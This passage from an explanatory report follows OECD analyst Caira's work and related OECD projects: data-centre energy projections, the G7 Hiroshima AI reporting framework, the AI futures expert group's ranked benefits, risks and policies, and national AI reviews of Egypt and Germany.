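The OECD deserves some credit for including the 783 TWh projection, which would have seemed alarming when the trend was flat. The projection now looks too low by about a fifth or more. The OECD also warned that the flat trend might not last, and concluded that the global estimates could be too low. One Chinese institute had put China's data centres alone at 200 TWh in 2020, nearly as much as the IEA's estimate for the whole world, though it was unclear whether the Chinese figure included 5G networks and bitcoin mining.

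The report was also right about local strain. It mentions housing developments halted for lack of power, and data centres that used 11% of Ireland's metered electricity.

The OECD did not foresee how soon AI would drive total data centre electricity use. It treated AI as a small fraction of that use, which was a fair reading of the evidence then. The IEA has since found that electricity use in AI-focused data centres rose by 50% in 2025 alone, and expects it to triple between 2025 and 2030. ChatGPT came out about two weeks after the OECD's report, so few of the figures the OECD had could have shown this growth.

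AI's total energy use has grown even as AI has become more efficient. According to the IEA, the energy needed for a given AI task has fallen at least tenfold annually in recent years. If simple AI text queries replaced every conventional internet search, they would use less than 4 TWh a year. However, people increasingly use AI for video generation, reasoning and long agentic tasks, which can take hundreds or thousands of times more energy per query. This looks like the rebound effect the OECD described, though some of these new uses would surely have emerged even if efficiency had improved more slowly.

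Operating emissions are likely to matter for longer than the report's 80% projection for production suggests. Kitson (2026) reports in *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030* that the IEA expects this rise while electricity use doubles. If both figures start from the same year, emissions per kilowatt-hour will fall by only about 15%. The invented data centre's emissions would fall from 0.4 kg to 0.34 kg per kilowatt-hour, still far above 0.05 kg.

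Regions differ widely from this average. Kitson cites projections that by 2030 natural gas will supply around 60% of the electricity for data centres in the United States, and coal will supply nearly half of the electricity for AI data centres in China. In the European Union, renewables will meet around 70% of demand. Production will therefore become a large share of the footprint in Europe well before it does in the United States or China.

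### Which gaps have narrowed?

The clearest progress has been in separating AI from other computing. The IEA now publishes growth rates for AI-focused data centres, whereas the OECD had only one company's energy share and another's customer spending. The category is still approximate because it is based on whole data centres rather than the jobs they run, and ordinary data centres can run AI too.

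Data collection has improved less. IANS's *Data center electricity demand to grow nearly 26 pc globally in 2026* (2026) cites an estimate of 447 TWh for 2025, 38 TWh below the IEA's figure. That gap is larger than the highest estimate the Google proxy would give for AI's total electricity use in 2020. The estimates also don't seem to be converging on a common standard, since an 8% difference for a year already past would be hard to explain if everyone counted the same buildings in the same way.

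Limited disclosure by companies remains a large part of the problem. The IEA tracks the construction of AI data centres by satellite, but it still asks technology companies to disclose their energy use more systematically. Governments could also do more, since open-data policies for electricity cover only 10% of world consumption.

Researchers have begun to consider AI's direct and indirect impacts together, as the OECD did in 2022. *From Efficiency Gains to Rebound Effects* (2025) covers both and describes the field as still divided over whether AI's benefits outweigh its harms. On energy, the IEA estimates that well-documented uses of AI could save over 13 exajoules by 2035, or 3% of the world's final energy consumption, if barriers to wider use disappear. Working with the OECD, it also used economic modelling to estimate that AI-driven growth could raise world energy demand by 1 to 4%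 in the same year.

These two estimates are close to the net assessment the OECD asked for, and they roughly cancel out. The potential saving depends on energy companies and factories adopting AI widely, and the growth is uncertain too. So nobody can yet say with confidence whether AI's indirect effect on energy use will be good or bad, let alone its effect on water or wildlife.

There is less to report on equity. The regional projections above cover the United States, China and the European Union, which were also the three leading producers of research on AI and the environment in 2022. These projections show little about what emerging economies will face.

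### Her climate post and talks

The OECD launched the report at COP27, the United Nations climate conference in Egypt, on 15 November 2022. Caira and Kirnberger presented it, and the planned panel included Costa Rica's deputy energy minister and a former IEA expert. The OECD's *What is the environmental footprint of artificial intelligence?* (2022) describes the session and, like the report, presents AI as both a help to climate action and a growing user of electricity and water.

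Two days later she published "Can AI help save the planet?" on the OECD's AI blog with Strier, Kirnberger and Tiedrich. The OECD's summary of the post is that "AI computing has positive and negative effects on the planet", a cautious answer to the title's question that matches the report's division of impacts. Since Strier and Tiedrich co-chaired the two groups of experts behind the report, the post was probably meant more to publicise their joint work than to set out Caira's own position.

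## What part did she have in the OECD's work on generative AI, the G7 and AI futures?

In the two years after that post, the OECD published several works on where AI might lead and on generative AI, which produces new text, images, sound, video or code in response to a prompt. There is no evidence that Caira wrote any of them.

The OECD's 2023 paper on generative AI lists three other people as authors. The OECD published its G7 report of September 2023 and its AI futures report of November 2024 under its own name, and Caira's staff profile mentions neither. She may still have contributed, since the profile's list of publications also leaves out the blueprint. But working in the same division as the people who did this work is not a reason to credit her with it.

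*Initial policy considerations for generative artificial intelligence* (Lorenz, Perset and Berryhill, 2023) came out on 18 September 2023. It describes the problems facing policy makers: changes in the job market, uncertainty over copyright, biased output, and false content that could distort public debate or incite violence. Perset headed the OECD's AI unit.

### What worried the G7

In May 2023 the leaders of the G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, began the Hiroshima AI Process and called for an early review of generative AI's opportunities and risks. The OECD Secretariat compiled members' answers to a questionnaire in July and August, and the OECD published the resulting report, *G7 Hiroshima Process on Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2023), on 7 September.

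That October, Canada's privacy commissioner, Philippe Dufresne, told a parliamentary committee that disinformation worried the members most, with copyright apparently second and privacy third (openparliament.ca, 2023). He also listed bias among the top risks. On the positive side, a statement by the G7 ministers (2023) mentions productivity, innovation and entrepreneurship, healthcare and the climate crisis, in that order.

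It is easy to read too much into the ranking. So few governments took part that one or two different answers could have changed the order. The leaders had also picked the topics in May, so the results partly reflected their own priorities. The OECD calls the results a "snapshot in time" from the first half of 2023.

The ministers endorsed the report the day it came out, along with plans for guiding principles and a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. Some of their ten draft principles closely match the risks. The draft addresses disinformation through watermarks, which help people recognise AI-generated content, and it also covers privacy policies and security. The ministers promised only to keep considering copyright. The report probably helped to organise the discussion, but the G7 would surely have taken up disinformation without it.

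### Company reports

On 30 October 2023 the leaders of the G7 (2023) told their ministers to finish a full policy framework by the end of the year. The framework included a voluntary code of conduct with 11 actions for organisations that develop advanced AI.

In 2024 the G7 asked the OECD for a way to monitor who follows the voluntary code. The OECD first tested a questionnaire with 20 organisations in 10 countries, according to the G7's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024). The final version, called the reporting framework, opened on 7 February 2025. Organisations answer questions based on the 11 actions, such as how they assess risks and report incidents, and the OECD publishes the answers online.

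The first companies reported that April. Thirteen, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, had committed to take part by the launch, according to Digital Policy Alert's *OECD launched framework to monitor application of the G7 Hiroshima AI Code* (2025). Perset and Fialho Esposito's *How are AI developers managing risks?* (2025), the first analysis, covered 20 submissions. CAIDP, a civil society group that follows the process, put the total at only 25 by 4 May 2026 in *Hiroshima AI Process* (2026).

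The OECD launched a simpler version on 28 May 2026 to attract smaller firms. It has separate questions for organisations that develop models, those that build applications and those that use AI, and covers AI agents. The OECD (2026) said more than 50 organisations had pledged to report. Its next review will include reports received by 1 September 2026.

The longer list does not necessarily cover the most powerful models better. It includes a preparatory school and the Paris transport operator RATP, but not Anthropic, Google or NTT, which had all committed to the first round. They may have joined since, as organisations can report at any time.

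These reports have some value because they put a company's stated practices on the public record, where customers, journalists and regulators can compare them with its conduct. Because every company answers the same questions, a missing or vague answer is also easier to spot than in a company's own brochure.

But each company describes itself, and a well-written account of a safety test doesn't show that the test was good or that a bad result would have delayed a product. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI belonged to the task force that advised on the framework, according to the OECD's *The G7 Hiroshima AI Process*, so they also had a say in the questions.

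The reports show even less about companies that don't submit one, which may well be those with the most to hide. The OECD saw "a cultural shift towards voluntary transparency in AI governance" in the first 20 submissions, but 20 volunteers, many of which had publicly promised to take part, are weak evidence of a shift in the industry.

### From 131 ideas to three lists of ten

The OECD's Expert Group on AI Futures looked further ahead. Its co-chairs were Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley; Francesca Rossi, who leads IBM's work on AI ethics; and Michael Schönstein of the German Federal Chancellery. According to PPC Land's trade-press article *OECD expert group maps future AI landscape*, 70 specialists worked on the group's report.

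The group's survey began in August 2023. The OECD had collected ideas from research, earlier events and the members themselves, and ended up with 21 possible benefits, 43 risks and 67 policy solutions. Members scored each of these 131 items from 0 to 10 on two scales, as the OECD explains in its summary of the group's second meeting:

- **Importance** is how much governments should focus on the item, given both the size of its possible effects and their probability.
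- **Actionability** is how much a group of like-minded governments could achieve, assuming they had the political will. The OECD suggested thinking 10 to 20 years ahead.

Items that scored high for both importance and actionability were "policy opportunities". An item that scored, say, 9 for importance and 3 for actionability needed "heightened attention". Several members wanted the OECD to make clear that a low actionability score meant a problem was hard to solve, not that governments could ignore it.

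The OECD also calculated the variance of the scores, because an average doesn't show how much the experts disagreed. For example, an item would average 5 whether ten experts all gave it 5 or five gave it 0 and five gave it 10, but the variance would be 0 in the first case and 25 in the second.

By August 2024 the group counted 21 benefits, 38 risks and 66 policy options (OECD, 2024), so it had presumably merged or dropped a few. The report then prioritised the ten most important of each, which cut just over half of the benefits, 74% of the risks and 85% of the policy options. A benefit could therefore make the list if it ranked near the middle, while a risk had to be in roughly the top quarter.

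The OECD published *Assessing potential future artificial intelligence risks, benefits and policy imperatives* on 14 November 2024. The table follows the order of the OECD's summary, *AI's potential futures*. Items in the same row are not pairs.

| Benefits | Risks | Policy priorities |
|---|---|---|
| Faster scientific breakthroughs | Sophisticated cyberattacks | Clearer rules, especially on liability |
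| Growth and productivity | Manipulation and disinformation | "Red lines" against harmful uses |
| Less poverty and inequality | Races between companies or countries | Disclosure of how developers build and test models |
| Help with global problems such as climate change | AI objectives that don't match human intentions | Risk management throughout a system's life |
| Better decisions and forecasts | Excessive concentration of power | Less competitive racing |
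| Better information | Incidents in critical systems | Investment in safety research |
| Better healthcare and education | Invasive surveillance | Preparing workers for disruption |
| Better jobs | Governments unable to keep up | A stronger civil society |
| Empowered citizens | Opaque systems and poor accountability | Preventing excessive concentration of power |
| Transparent institutions | Worse inequality | Policies aimed at specific benefits |

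Liability rules would settle who is responsible when an AI system causes harm. Red lines would ban some uses, such as those that severely infringe human rights. The safety research would cover ways to explain what AI systems do, align them with human values and test them for dangerous abilities.

Concentration of power is the risk closest to Caira's work on AI compute. The OECD is concerned that a few companies in a few countries dominate AI development, including access to the computing infrastructure needed to train the most advanced models. This adds a political danger to the compute divide, because such companies could use their control of the market to gain political power.

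The risks of racing and concentration of power each have a matching policy, but cyberattacks, at the top of the list of risks, are covered only by general measures such as risk management. Inequality is on two of the three lists because AI could reduce it or make it worse, depending on who shares in the gains.

A ranking by invited experts shows what they thought governments should focus on at the time. It can help an official with a small staff choose among forty possible problems, but it does not measure how likely each problem is. The importance score combined size and probability, so an unlikely catastrophe and a frequent, smaller harm could receive the same score, though they call for quite different policies.

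The choice of experts also affects the result. Some members of the group suspected that people favour topics they already know, which might explain why AI safety did well and why risks scored somewhat higher than benefits. Others noted that the survey barely covered how fast AI would change, although governments can handle slow change much more easily than sudden change.

More experts would only partly help. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) drew on 272 experts and used the Delphi method, in which participants usually answer in rounds and see the group's responses in between. A few unusual scores matter less in a panel of that size, and anyone can check the analysis because the data are public. But many of the study's authors were also on the panel, so its results too depend on who took part.

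The OECD has since moved from ranking risks to describing how quickly AI might improve. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) presents four scenarios, from a standstill to rapid acceleration, without giving probabilities. Hamish Hobbs of the OECD's Strategic Foresight Unit drafted the paper. Caira is not an author and is not among the people thanked.

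### Country reviews and other policy work

Caira's documented policy work outside the compute reports is more practical and includes at least two reviews of national AI policy, for Egypt and Germany, both published in 2024.

She and Lucia Russo, a fellow OECD analyst who later co-wrote the cloud paper, prepared the *OECD Artificial Intelligence Review of Egypt*. The review compares Egypt's policies with the ten OECD AI Principles, which Egypt adopted in 2021, becoming the first Arab and African country to do so. It draws on interviews held online and during a visit in November 2022.

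The finding closest to her other work is that Egypt's national AI strategy gives no details of the country's compute capacity or needs. Egypt has some public supercomputers, including at Cairo University and the national weather service, but the OECD (2024) found no domestic options for AI cloud computing. It gave Egypt essentially the same advice as the blueprint, recommending an inventory that would look at the needs of different groups of users and offering its own work on measuring compute as a guide.

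Egypt may have an opportunity to follow the blueprint. In September 2026 its planning minister said that the government had begun working with the OECD on a national AI strategy, according to Business Today Egypt's *Egypt works with OECD on five-year national AI strategy* (2026). A compute inventory in the strategy would be fairly good evidence that the blueprint had influenced a government.

Her part in the German review was smaller. According to the OECD, Russo led the review and Caira was a lead author of two of its ten chapters, chapter 4 with Russo and Noah Oder and chapter 9 with Johannes Leon Kirnberger. Three German ministries had invited the review and one of them helped to pay for it, which may have influenced its praise.

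One favourable finding was that Germany had succeeded in linking AI with climate protection, according to a press release from Germany's trade and investment agency, *OECD Deems Germany “Global Leader” in Artificial Intelligence*, on Presseportal. The finding probably comes from chapter 9, since AI and climate is Kirnberger's field. The release's headline goes further than the passage it quotes from the review, which is that the national strategy had laid the foundation for leadership in AI research.

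Caira's OECD profile also lists her in the Expert Group on Trustworthy AI Investment, without describing her role. The subject fits her other work on investment, but the listing doesn't show that she contributed to any of the group's conclusions.

Her most recent post on the OECD's AI blog is "Deliberate, inclusive AI policies to empower women in Africa", published on International Women's Day, 8 March 2024. She shares the byline with Nagham ElHoussamy, Conrad Tucker, Peter Addo, Rachel Adams, Linda Bonyo and Kirnberger. All seven put their names to the case for deliberate policy in the title, but the post presents highlights from a discussion, so individual points may have come from other speakers.
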